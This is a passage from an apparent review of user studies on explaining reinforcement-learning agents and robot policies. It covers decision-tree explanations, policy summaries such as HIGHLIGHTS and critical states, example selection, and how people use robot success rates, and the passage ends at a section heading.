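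The best format may depend on the reader. People with little computer science experience gained relatively more from the simplified text, while those with more experience gained relatively more from the diagram or the program. But only 46 participants reported any such experience, so they probably don't account for all of the diagram's advantage.

Before this, each participant had watched a longer video in which the car either crashed or reached a finish line, although the policy was the same in both. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude to the system but had no measurable effect on how well they predicted its behavior.

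This experiment shows what people can do with a complete and correct explanation, which household robots are unlikely to offer. The tree was the car's real policy and only three questions deep. An engineer can train a tree to imitate a neural network, but Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that the result may be only an understandable approximation. A tree that covered everything a kitchen robot does would also be far too large to read. Participants could consult the explanation while answering, so the test measured how well they could use it rather than what they would remember a week later. *ReShap* (2026) describes a similar test, in which people work out an agent's action in Atari games from a readable version of its policy.

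### Which goal is the agent pursuing?

Towers and colleagues asked people what an agent was trying to achieve, rather than what it would do next. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman*, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The first agent earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these pills make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it lived, so it learned to die quickly.

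The researchers showed 100 people moments from these games, each with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
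| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and only the video helped people do better than that for all four goals. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, which people could recognise by the minus sign because only its rewards were negative. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People seem to have imagined what they themselves would be doing if they were paying attention to the bright parts of the screen.

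People were badly overconfident. When given the description of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of these were right. Those who were very confident got 21% right, a lower share than those who weren't. The video was the only explanation for which more confident answers were generally more accurate.

Participants' overall ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the description of the next action, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. They gave the expected rewards the lowest rating but were second most accurate with them. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and either how well people thought they understood an explanation or how easy they found it to identify the goal. They also cite two earlier studies of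 agents trained on different rewards, in which people performed poorly but felt confident.

In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants strongly agreed that causal diagrams helped them understand what a team of agents was doing, but ratings like these can't prove that the diagrams actually helped.

The experiment has several weaknesses. No group answered without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the video added to watching the agent play. There were only four questions per explanation, and some participants said they were confused about what to do. The task also suited some explanations better than others. A saliency map or a description of the next action concerns a single move, and a move to the left is compatible with all four goals. So the results are strong evidence that people can't infer an agent's goal from such explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations are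 useless for other purposes.

### What the agent expected to see

Other experiments from 2025 had better results. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explain a failure by showing users a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to do the right thing. Their agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers add a second network that predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it.

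Suppose a robot walks past the kettle without picking it up. The forward model predicts what the kitchen would look like if the robot had picked it up. The backward model then works out what the kitchen should have looked like just before. If that picture shows the kettle on the left of the stove, but it is really on the right, the couple have probably found why the robot didn't pick it up. They can address this by moving the kettle, without changing the robot's software.

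The experiment used a simple game in which an agent gathered ingredients for a fictional kind of coffee. Before each attempt, the researchers removed, moved or blocked something. Participants saw a video of the failed attempt and four snapshots from it. To identify the cause, they then chose an object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Half of the roughly 70 participants also saw a picture of what the agent had expected next to each snapshot.

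People found the cause 64.9% of the time with these pictures and 26.5% of the time without them. The difference was significant for all four kinds of change. The figures were 86% and 33% when the researchers had moved an essential object, and 27% and 3% when they had removed an object the recipe didn't need. People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took no longer, unlike Anderson's participants, who struggled with two explanations at once. A picture of a kitchen is probably much easier to take in than 24 bars.

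The main reservation is that Singh and colleagues made the agents fail in a way that suits this explanation. They trained each agent in surroundings that never changed, so that it would struggle with any change. A difference between the training surroundings and the current ones caused every failure. Because the picture showed the training surroundings, people could find the cause partly by comparing the two. A household robot may fail in this way when somebody reorganises the cupboards. But it may also drop a glass in a kitchen that looks exactly like the one it was trained in, and then the picture would show no difference.

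### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any action, whether or not that reason is the real one. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to base the explanation on the agent's behaviour. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent, then give a language model the path of questions that leads to the agent's current action and have it write an explanation. The method needs only records of what the agent did in each state, so it works without access to the agent's internal workings.

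The test case was a rescue team in a building of 20 rooms, with an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims. In one version, the engineer explores every room before clearing anything. If it walks past visible rubble, the path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, and the language model can conclude that it is exploring. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the engineer was trying to rescue people, so language models also seem to expect machines to do what a sensible person would do. In 20 situations that fitted either strategy, ten for the engineer and ten for the medic, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy 18 times with the path and never without it.

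Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The explanations based on the tree significantly improved their predictions. They also worked significantly better than explanations a language model wrote from raw samples of the agent's behaviour, and better than the path written out in stock phrases. The researchers found no significant difference from explanations written by a human expert, but with so few people they could easily have missed one.

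Once again, people's preferences didn't match what helped them. They predicted the agent better with the tree-based explanations than with those written from raw samples, but they didn't clearly prefer the tree-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing but preferred it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

Some explanations contained false statements. The researchers asked participants to mark anything wrong or illogical, and found no significant relationship between what participants marked and what was false. The false statements also had no significant effect on participants' predictions. The false details may not have mattered for the agent's next move, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

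A false explanation can lead users to predict some of a robot's actions correctly and others wrongly. Suppose the robot leaves a wine glass on the table because its camera can't detect clear glass, and its app explains that the glass was too close to the edge. The couple will correctly predict that the robot will leave any glass close to the edge. But they will also expect it to clear glasses from the middle of the table, and it will leave those too. A test of whether users can predict the robot's next action might never expose this mistake, especially if it showed only glasses near the edge.

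Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers need to prevent false statements instead of relying on users to catch them. Basing the explanation on the tree greatly reduced false statements but did not eliminate them. The tree is also an imitation of the agent, so a faithful account of the tree may still give the wrong reason for the agent's decision. The trees in this method also need structured facts as input, such as which rooms contain rubble, and can't yet work from camera images.

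### What the tests say about limits

Predicting an agent's next action is different from knowing its limits. If 95 of every 100 situations in a test are routine, someone who always predicts the routine action can score 95% without knowing any of the agent's limits. Even a correct prediction in an unusual situation may not reveal them. A robot's owners may know that it will reach for a crystal glass, but not whether it will drop the glass.

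A few experiments come closer to testing whether people understand a system's limits. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, people could answer that the car would keep its speed and crash into the car ahead, which meant predicting a failure. The paper doesn't report separately how well people did on such cases. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people looked at a map of a rescue scene with four agents and answered questions about which tasks the agents would carry out. They did better with text that separated the certain conditions from the uncertain ones. A robot's owner needs to make the same distinction, between a door that must be open for the robot to succeed and one that was just open most of the times it succeeded.

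Knowing an agent's goal can help a user foresee harmful behaviour, but the user learns little about the agent's ability. It would warn the owner of Riedl's hypothetical robot, which robbed a pharmacy because it had to fetch a drug as quickly as possible. But a *Ms. Pacman* agent can be trying to survive and still be bad at it. Towers and colleagues suspect that their agents' occasional poor moves may have made the goals harder to recognise.

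Finding the cause of a failure is closest to learning a limit, because the cause often suggests a condition to avoid. Someone who learns that the agent failed because the kettle had moved can guess that moving the cups would also make it fail. But Singh and colleagues did not ask participants to make that guess. They also told participants that something had gone wrong and included the moment it happened among the snapshots. Owners often have to notice a failure themselves, and it may already have caused damage by then.

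*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a real robot arm that has to carry a mug over a table while keeping it upright, low, and away from a laptop and people. The arm tells the user which of these requirements it hasn't learned well. The experiment compares this explanation with letting people watch the arm fail, but the measure is whether they then give the arm better demonstrations. If the explanation also changed where people were willing to leave their laptops, that would be direct evidence that they had learned a limit.

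Most of this evidence still comes from games. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far used only simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games, to try explanations that show how a different situation would change a learned agent's choice. *BXRL* (2026) leaves open whether explaining patterns of behaviour, rather than single actions, improves people's understanding and decisions where safety matters. The experiments were also short. Anderson's sessions lasted two hours and most of the online studies took less than half an hour, whereas owners have months to learn, forget and install updates.

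A more direct test would show people photographs of ten kitchens that the robot hasn't worked in, five of which it can handle. They would estimate its chance of success in each one, and then the robot would try. Someone who always trusted the robot, or never did, would be right about five kitchens, so only a person who had learned something about its limits could reliably do better.

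## Experiments with selected examples of behaviour

To do well on such a test, people need to have seen the robot in the situations that separate the kitchens it can handle from the ones it can't. These situations are rare in ordinary use, so researchers have tried selecting scenes for people to watch. A *policy summary* is a small set of examples of a system's behaviour, chosen to show how it acts in general. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such summaries are meant to give users an overview of a policy's strengths and weaknesses from a few informative sequences.

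Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue against simply showing people long recordings, because much of what a system does is uninteresting, like a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. Viewers may also give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* compares a policy summary to the videos sports scouts make of a player's best moments, except that a policy summary should also include the mistakes.

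### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, choose scenes by how much the robot's next action matters. On an empty motorway, a self-driving car can speed up or slow down a little without changing the outcome. If a car in front brakes hard, the self-driving car has to brake too. They call a state like this *critical* and define the term in two ways.

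One definition uses the policy's probabilities. The entropy H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is low when the policy nearly always chooses the same action in state *s*, and high when it spreads its choices evenly. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold *t*:

C_π = {s : H(π(·|s)) < t}.

The other definition uses the agent's action values, Q(s, a). A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average of all |A| actions:

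C_π = {s : max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t}.

Suppose a robot has four possible actions and is holding a wet glass over the edge of the counter. It moves the glass inwards with probability 0.97 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.01, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. When its arm is empty and the counter is clear, it takes each action with probability 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, only the state with the glass is critical. Now suppose the action values are 10, −6, −6 and −6 with the glass over the edge, and 10, 9.8, 9.8 and 9.6 with the empty arm. The averages are −2 and 9.8, so the gaps between the highest value and the average are 12 and 0.2. With a threshold of 5, the same state is critical under the second definition.

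How well the entropy definition works depends on how engineers trained the policy. Huang and colleagues rewarded their policies for acting as randomly as possible while still doing the task well, so the policies learned to be consistent only where consistency mattered. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always does the same thing in a given state, and every state would then be critical by the entropy definition. Even with their own policies, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy.

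Neither definition suits a robot trained by imitation very well. Such a robot usually has no action values, and its entropy partly reflects how much the demonstrators varied. If they all happened to put the salt to the left of the pepper, the robot's entropy would be low for that choice, even though the position of the salt doesn't matter.

### When people take control

Huang and colleagues imagine a user who sees the robot's critical states before deciding whether to use it. If the robot acts wrongly in one of them, or if the set includes a harmless scene or omits a dangerous one, the user can reject the robot. A user who accepts it can supervise it and take control only in situations it seems unable to handle.

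They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Participants first looked at six situations and agreed that only two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. They then learned about a policy in one of six ways. One group read only that it won 95% of the time. The other five saw sets of scenes that the researchers put together by hand: a correct set, a set with a critical scene missing, two sets that wrongly included a harmless scene, and a set in which the paddle made a wrong move. Finally, everyone looked at the six situations again and said whether they would take control.

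People reacted most strongly to the wrong move. Compared with people who had seen the correct set, those who saw it trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. They also took control significantly more often in two of the six situations.

Many people also chose to take control needlessly. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set said they would take over in a critical situation, although they had just watched the paddle handle similar ones correctly. People who had read only the success rate tended to make this choice more often. Taking over needlessly does no harm in Pong, but a household robot is of little use if its owner takes every wine glass out of its gripper.

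A second experiment used real neural-network policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000, crashed about once in 640, and failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10% of states, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies, either in these ten states, in randomly chosen states or in one minute of continuous driving.

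People who had seen the critical scenes said they would take control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups made no significant distinction. This is a good result because the policies' crash rates differed by less than 10%. But the finding combines answers about seven situations, so it doesn't establish that people would take over when the worse policy failed. Seeing critical scenes also made people less likely to take control from either policy, which is useful with the better policy but may mean missing a needed intervention with the worse one.

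### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

HIGHLIGHTS gives the glass over the edge a score of 16 and the empty arm 0.4. Its measure differs from that of Huang and colleagues when only one action is disastrous. If the actions have values of 10, 10, 10 and −6, HIGHLIGHTS still scores the state 16, but the gap Huang and colleagues use, between the best action and the average, is only 4, below the threshold of 5. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them. For example, a robot arm can almost always smash the glass it is holding, so nearly every state in which it holds a glass would look important.

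The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator 50 times and keeps the five most important scenes. Each scene lasts 40 steps, including ten after the important state, so that viewers can see what happens next. When a new state scores higher than the least important one in the summary, its scene replaces the scene for that state. The summary can therefore contain five versions of the same near miss. To reduce this repetition, the variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that state's scene only if the new state is more important.

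Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they chose the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five scenes of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random scenes. The opening scenes misled people who compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. Owners could make the same mistake if they judge a household robot by its first evening.

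In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where the basic version helped less. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen the weakest agent get caught by a ghost.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In the first experiment, they chose between the middle and best agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random scenes, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

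This experiment tested whether people could choose the better of two agents, as a buyer would. It didn't test whether they could tell where an agent fails, which an owner needs to know. After a software update, though, an owner also has two versions to compare, and Amir and Amir suggest that showing scenes in which two agents act differently might work better than summarizing each agent separately.

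### How people fill in the rest

A viewer has to predict from a few scenes what the robot will do in all the others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. A person may look for the most similar scene and expect the same action, or infer the agent's goal and work out what it would do to reach it. Suppose the couple see the robot put a tall glass at the back of the rack. Someone who reasons by similarity expects it to put the next tall glass there too. Someone who reasons by goals may decide that the robot is keeping the front clear, and expect it to put a tall jug at the back as well.

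Reasoning by similarity works best with scenes that resemble as many other situations as possible, and reasoning by goals with scenes that rule out other goals. Lage and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose scenes for each way of reasoning. In computer simulations, a summary generally allowed the most accurate predictions when the viewer reasoned in the way the summary was designed for.

In one study, 147 people saw summaries of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its action in nine new situations. In one task, the agent chose drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In this task, 78% of participants described reasoning by similarity, and only one described reasoning by goals. Participants whose summary matched reasoning by similarity predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for those with the other summary and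 25% for random guessing.

In the other task, an agent moved across a grid of coloured squares, and the type of summary made no difference to accuracy (38% and 37%). Participants were more divided here: 27% described reasoning by goals and 15% by similarity. Those who reasoned by goals were much more accurate (66% compared with 27%), whichever summary they had seen. How a person reasons can evidently matter more than the choice of scenes. Even with the best summary in this study, the average participant was wrong more than half the time.

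A language model can do some of the work of finding patterns in an agent's behaviour. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) turns 50 runs of an agent into written descriptions of what the agent observed and did, then has GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. According to one summary, an agent avoided moving obstacles when its path was clear but behaved inconsistently when the obstacles were close together, a pattern that viewers might need many videos to notice. In a user study, people preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and were at least as good at identifying which agent a summary described. The agents acted in simple grids, where hand-written rules could describe every scene. A household robot would first need software that describes its camera images correctly.

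### Choosing examples for a particular person

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) points out that choosing scenes by entropy or action values ignores what the viewer already believes. If a couple already know that the robot can't handle crystal, they learn nothing from another scene that shows this.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, present a system called AI Teacher that chooses examples according to an estimate of the user's beliefs. It starts with a list of hypotheses that the user might hold about the robot, each with a probability *b(e)*. After the user sees the robot take action *a* in state *s*, the new probability of hypothesis *e* is

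b′(e) ∝ π_e(a|s) b(e),

where π_e(a|s) is the probability of that action if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the couple think three rules are equally likely: the robot clears the nearest item first, glasses first, or plates first. If they see it pick up a glass that is also the nearest item, they can rule out only "plates first". If they see it reach past a plate for a glass, only "glasses first" is left. AI Teacher searches for sequences of examples like the second one. It also lets users set up their own situations to see what the robot does, and gives them quizzes.

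In the experiment, 24 people learned about three simulated robots, with 25 examples for each. They learned about one robot from examples chosen by an earlier algorithm, one from situations they set up themselves, and one from a mixture of AI Teacher's examples and their own. They then answered 20 questions about what each robot would do, and scored 75% on average. For a recycling robot, people scored 90% with the mixture and 68% with the earlier algorithm's examples, but only eight people used each method for that robot. Across all the robots, the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. People did about as well with only their own situations as with the mixture, so AI Teacher's examples may have added little.

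Participants strongly preferred trying things out, and 92% rated it as important to their learning. Many found the robot with the fewest possible states the hardest to understand. This robot navigated a room and sometimes drove backwards, which people may not have expected. Users may therefore need more examples to understand robots that behave unlike people than to understand robots with more complicated tasks.

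Qian and Unhelkar (2024), in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training*, used the same system with a real robot that sorted coloured blocks into two bins. Half of the 24 participants trained only with an animated version, and the other half could also use the real robot. Both groups predicted its behaviour in ordinary scenes almost perfectly, at 97% and 100%. The researchers also tested them on scenes the robot's designers hadn't planned for, with unfamiliar objects, several objects in one place or different lighting. People who had used the real robot scored 81% on these scenes and the others 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

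This is one of the few experiments that tested predictions about a real robot in conditions its designers had not planned for. Participants with access to the robot used it to look for such conditions. One tried a green packet of gum and green marker pens to see whether the robot would mistake them for green blocks, and another put a shoe on the table. But the group with the robot also trained for about four times as long as the other group, so even the small difference in scores may not come from the robot's physical presence. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people without the robot did well by guessing that it would ignore unfamiliar objects. A neural network might be less predictable than this robot, which identified objects with hand-written rules.

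AI Teacher starts from the same assumptions about every user. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) instead use quizzes to estimate each user's beliefs and choose examples to correct them. To test the estimates, they told 33 people online what a robot was trying to do and checked whether the algorithm could infer this from their quiz answers. For a rescue robot, the algorithm identified exactly the right policy for 12 people and a very similar one for seven. For a navigation robot, it was exactly right for two and nearly right for 12.

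Some of the errors probably came from the participants. People who had read a description of the navigation robot's goal predicted only about half of its actions correctly, so a sentence about a robot's purpose is evidently not enough to predict what it will do next.

In the main experiment, 30 students learned how two robots behaved and were then told that a software update might have changed the robots. Everyone saw six examples of each robot's new behaviour, which were personalised for 15 students and standard for the other 15. Students with personalised examples then scored 86% on questions about the navigation robot's priorities, compared with 71% for students with standard examples. For the rescue robot, the scores were 88% and 77%. The benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and no significance test was reported for these differences, but the experiment addresses the problem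 that Bansal and colleagues found with updates.

### Learning by steering

People can also learn about a system by trying to make it do something. In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) gave 22 pairs of people half an hour with an agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart. One player could move and resize two circles that influenced the cart. The other could see the gates the cart had to pass and gave directions. Nobody explained what the circles did, and half the pairs didn't know an AI was controlling the cart.

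Fourteen pairs reached a level the researchers consider good. This standard was generous, since six of them averaged only one to three gates before the cart failed, and even the easiest level had four. The best pair averaged 11 gates and rarely needed to override the agent, because they had found positions for the circles that let it handle most of the task.

The players' theories were often wrong. Some compared the circles to magnets and others to wind or reversed gravity. Still, 20 of the 22 players who controlled the circles felt that they affected the cart, and most pairs found a way to use them. The agent also had a real limit. Its training hadn't taught it where the screen ended, so it could drive off the edge. Successful players learned to prevent this without knowing the cause. A robot's owner might similarly learn to put glasses near the middle of the counter without finding out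 why the robot drops glasses placed elsewhere.

The types of failure that people saw may have affected how much they learned. The best pairs saw both the pole fall and the cart leave the screen before they improved, while the weakest often saw the same failure many times in a row. They also spent less time playing and more time with the game paused, so the variety of failures may not explain the difference. This kind of learning requires failures to be harmless and quick to repeat, so it would work better for a robot handling towels than for one handling glasses.

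### Several robots at once

A home may eventually have several robots, and separate summaries of each can mislead an owner about what they do together. If the kitchen robot usually clears the table first and the vacuum cleaner usually starts with the kitchen, an owner may expect both to happen on the same evening. But the vacuum cleaner may start elsewhere whenever the kitchen robot is in the way.

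*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* presents a method for summarising the behaviour of a team whose members each see only part of the situation. The method produces a diagram of the tasks the team completed, labelled with the agents that did each one. Arrows show which tasks came before others, and if no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. In the user study, 20 people saw this information as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules for the team's three most common plans. They also saw a summary with a separate chart for each agent. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team summary and 3.1 with the separate charts, a significant difference. Although they knew how many questions they had got right, they rated the two summaries almost equally, and the team summary scored higher only for completeness.

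The behaviour of large teams may vary too much for this approach. In a simulated rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the three most common plans would cover only 3% of the runs. The diagrams also show only finished tasks, so an owner would have to notice unaided that a task was missing.

### Dangers that the policy's own values miss

A more serious weakness of both critical states and HIGHLIGHTS is that they choose scenes using the robot's own values or probabilities. Suppose a gentle grip on a crystal glass is worth 10 and a firm grip −50, because the glass shatters. If the robot has never handled crystal, it may estimate both at 10. The gap is then zero, so the scene gets the lowest possible importance and the couple never see it. These summaries can expose mistakes in situations the robot rates as important, but they are much less likely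 to expose mistakes in situations it wrongly rates as unimportant.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important. In the first experiment, people found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than the other summaries only for the best of the three Pac-Man agents. Amir and Amir think inaccurate values may have made the weaker agents' summaries less useful, though those agents also had fewer skills to show.

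Huang and colleagues reply that users can treat a situation missing from the examples as a warning. In their example, a self-driving car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, but not a pedestrian in the road where there is no crossing. A passenger who notices this will be ready to take control when someone steps into the road. By the same reasoning, a couple who see the robot take care with tumblers and wine glasses, but never see it handle crystal, should keep the crystal away from it.

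The Pong experiment tested whether people notice such an omission. One group saw the paddle reach a ball coming from one direction but did not see the scene with the ball coming from above. Their trust in the policy was not significantly lower than that of people who had seen both scenes. They tended to take control more often in the critical situations, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

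An omission should have been easier to notice in Pong than in a kitchen, because the game had only two critical situations and participants had judged both just before seeing the summary. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is simple, people assumed the policy would also cope with the case missing from the summary. The couple could make the same assumption about crystal after watching the robot handle a wine glass.

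A missing scene is also an ambiguous warning. In the driving experiment, the researchers classed 1,000 of each policy's 10,000 recorded states as critical and showed people ten of them. A scene could be missing because the policy didn't treat it as critical, because a similar scene was shown instead, or because it was never recorded. A passenger who took every missing scene as a warning would take control almost all the time. Huang and colleagues accept that their method puts a heavy burden on users, who have to know the task well and guess correctly which other states the robot treats as critical.

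Other methods choose examples without using the robot's values, but they can also miss its limits. Admoni and colleagues' summaries draw on every step of 50 ordinary runs, but an accident that happens once in 100 runs would probably not appear in them. AI Teacher and its personalised successor can only correct beliefs on their list of hypotheses. In the experiments, these hypotheses were about the robot's goals and priorities, such as which rescue task it does first. None was about whether the robot would succeed, so neither system would choose an example to correct the belief that the robot can carry crystal safely.

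As a remedy, Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, so that a gap in one agent's training matters less. This won't help if all the agents have the same gap. A manufacturer could instead draw up a list of hazards, such as crystal, a half-shut dishwasher door and a child's hand near the gripper, and show what the robot does in each case, whatever importance value it assigns. The couple would then see it grip a crystal glass as firmly as a tumbler, which is much easier to notice than a missing scene. Owners would still need to set up their own tests for hazards the manufacturer hasn't thought of, like the participant who put a shoe on the table.

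## Experiments with success rates, failure descriptions and the robot's own estimates

A manufacturer can demonstrate only the jobs that somebody has thought of, but owners will ask for others. A robot foundation model makes this possible because it accepts any request put into words. Engineers usually build one by taking a network that has already learned to connect images with text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. A robot running such a model may recognise a fondue set without ever having handled one, and an owner can still ask it to put the set away.

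These models are much less reliable at unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a system for detecting robot failures, reports success rates of 80–90% for tasks in their training and 30–60% for new ones. Later models are better, but household work is still hard for them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a policy built for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition set in simulated homes. On ten tasks that its developers reviewed in both years, the share of attempts that fully succeeded rose from 20% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. The robot did steps in the wrong order about half as often, but it still often failed to pick up or place objects accurately.

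Engineers usually summarize such tests with a *task success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. If the couple knew this rate for a job, they could compare it with the minimum that makes handing over the job worthwhile, such as 90% for the good glasses.

### What people do with a success rate

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues tested how people without robotics training use this figure and other information. They took 16 kitchen tasks from published evaluations of three models. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or who repeatedly misreported what they had just read. For each task, participants saw the request, a picture of the robot about to start, and a box with up to four kinds of information:

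- the robot's estimate of its success rate at the task;
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail;
- its actual success rate at a similar task;
- how it had actually failed at the similar task.

For a request to put a can of coke in a basket, a full box gave an estimated success rate of 60% and listed dropping the can on the counter as a possible failure. It also showed that the robot had succeeded in 70% of its attempts to put an aubergine in a pot, and had once missed the aubergine and hit the sink. Each participant saw all 16 combinations of information, from an empty box to a full one, each with a different task. They rated statements about the robot, then watched a video of a real attempt. The video was chosen at random, with the chance of seeing a success equal to the measured success rate.

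Each kind of information made people feel better able to judge the robot, and success rates did so more than failure descriptions. People were also more comfortable with the idea of the robot doing a task in their home when its success rate was higher.

Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from whether participants agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved the accuracy of these predictions, to 61.9%.

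People could have done better by ignoring the box. The 16 success rates in the paper's appendix average 65.9%, so someone who always expected success would be right about 66% of the time. With the estimate alone, someone could expect success at the 12 tasks with rates above 50% and failure at the other four, and be right about 76% of the time.

The scoring may explain part of the shortfall. A person who answered "neutral" about a task with a 60% success rate was reasonably unsure, but the researchers counted that answer as a prediction of failure, which would be wrong 60% of the time. The result therefore provides no evidence that the information helped people do better than simple optimism, but it doesn't show that they misread percentages.

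The success rate at a similar task did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because it was a poor guide to the success rate at the task itself. Three people from the researchers' laboratory had matched each task with the one that seemed to need the most similar skills. According to the appendix, the success rates of matched tasks differed by an average of 30 percentage points. One robot, for example, put a can of soup in the refrigerator in four attempts out of five, but a bottle of tea in only one out of five. Guessing 66% for every task would have been off by only 19 points on average. Tasks even tended to have lower success rates when their matches had higher ones, with a correlation of about −0.5.

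Some of this may be chance, because 11 of the 16 rates came from only five attempts each. Even the robot that wiped a cutting board five times out of five could have a failure rate of up to 45%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The two tasks in nine of the 16 pairs also came from evaluations of different models. But an owner who reads about a "similar task" in a brochure would face the same problems.

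When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%. At that rate, the couple would lose an average of 1.4 times the value of the help per good glass they handed over. But only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, so the average could hardly have been much higher, and the result isn't strong evidence that people are too easily satisfied.

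### What failure descriptions add

Failure descriptions did not significantly improve predictions either. This is unsurprising, because knowing that a robot may drop a can gives people little idea of how often it will. The description is more useful for deciding what to protect. If the couple know that their robot fails by dropping things, they can give it the plastic cups and keep the crystal away from it, even if its success rate is the same with both.

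In deciding whether to use a robot, 63% of participants said they would find the robot's estimate of how it would fail useful, and 71% said the same of descriptions of real failures at a similar task. For success rates, the figures were 79% for the robot's estimate and 84% for real rates at a similar task. When asked what else would help, some people wanted to know how bad a failure could be, whether the robot could recover from one, or how quickly it worked. Others wanted to watch it try the task several times.

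In a separate study, 14 people in a university lobby watched a real robot arm repeatedly try to put cans of soup on a shelf. The arm usually succeeded, but it sometimes missed a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one on the table. The participants also rated all four kinds of information as useful. They seemed more concerned about damage than the online participants were, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. They made no predictions, so the study can't show whether standing beside a robot helps people judge it.

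In their written answers, 31 online participants preferred to rely on real data and 30 preferred the robot's estimates. But the "estimates" were measured success rates that the researchers had presented as estimates. A real robot would have to estimate its success rate for a job it had never tried, and its estimate would be less accurate.

### When an estimate is worth having

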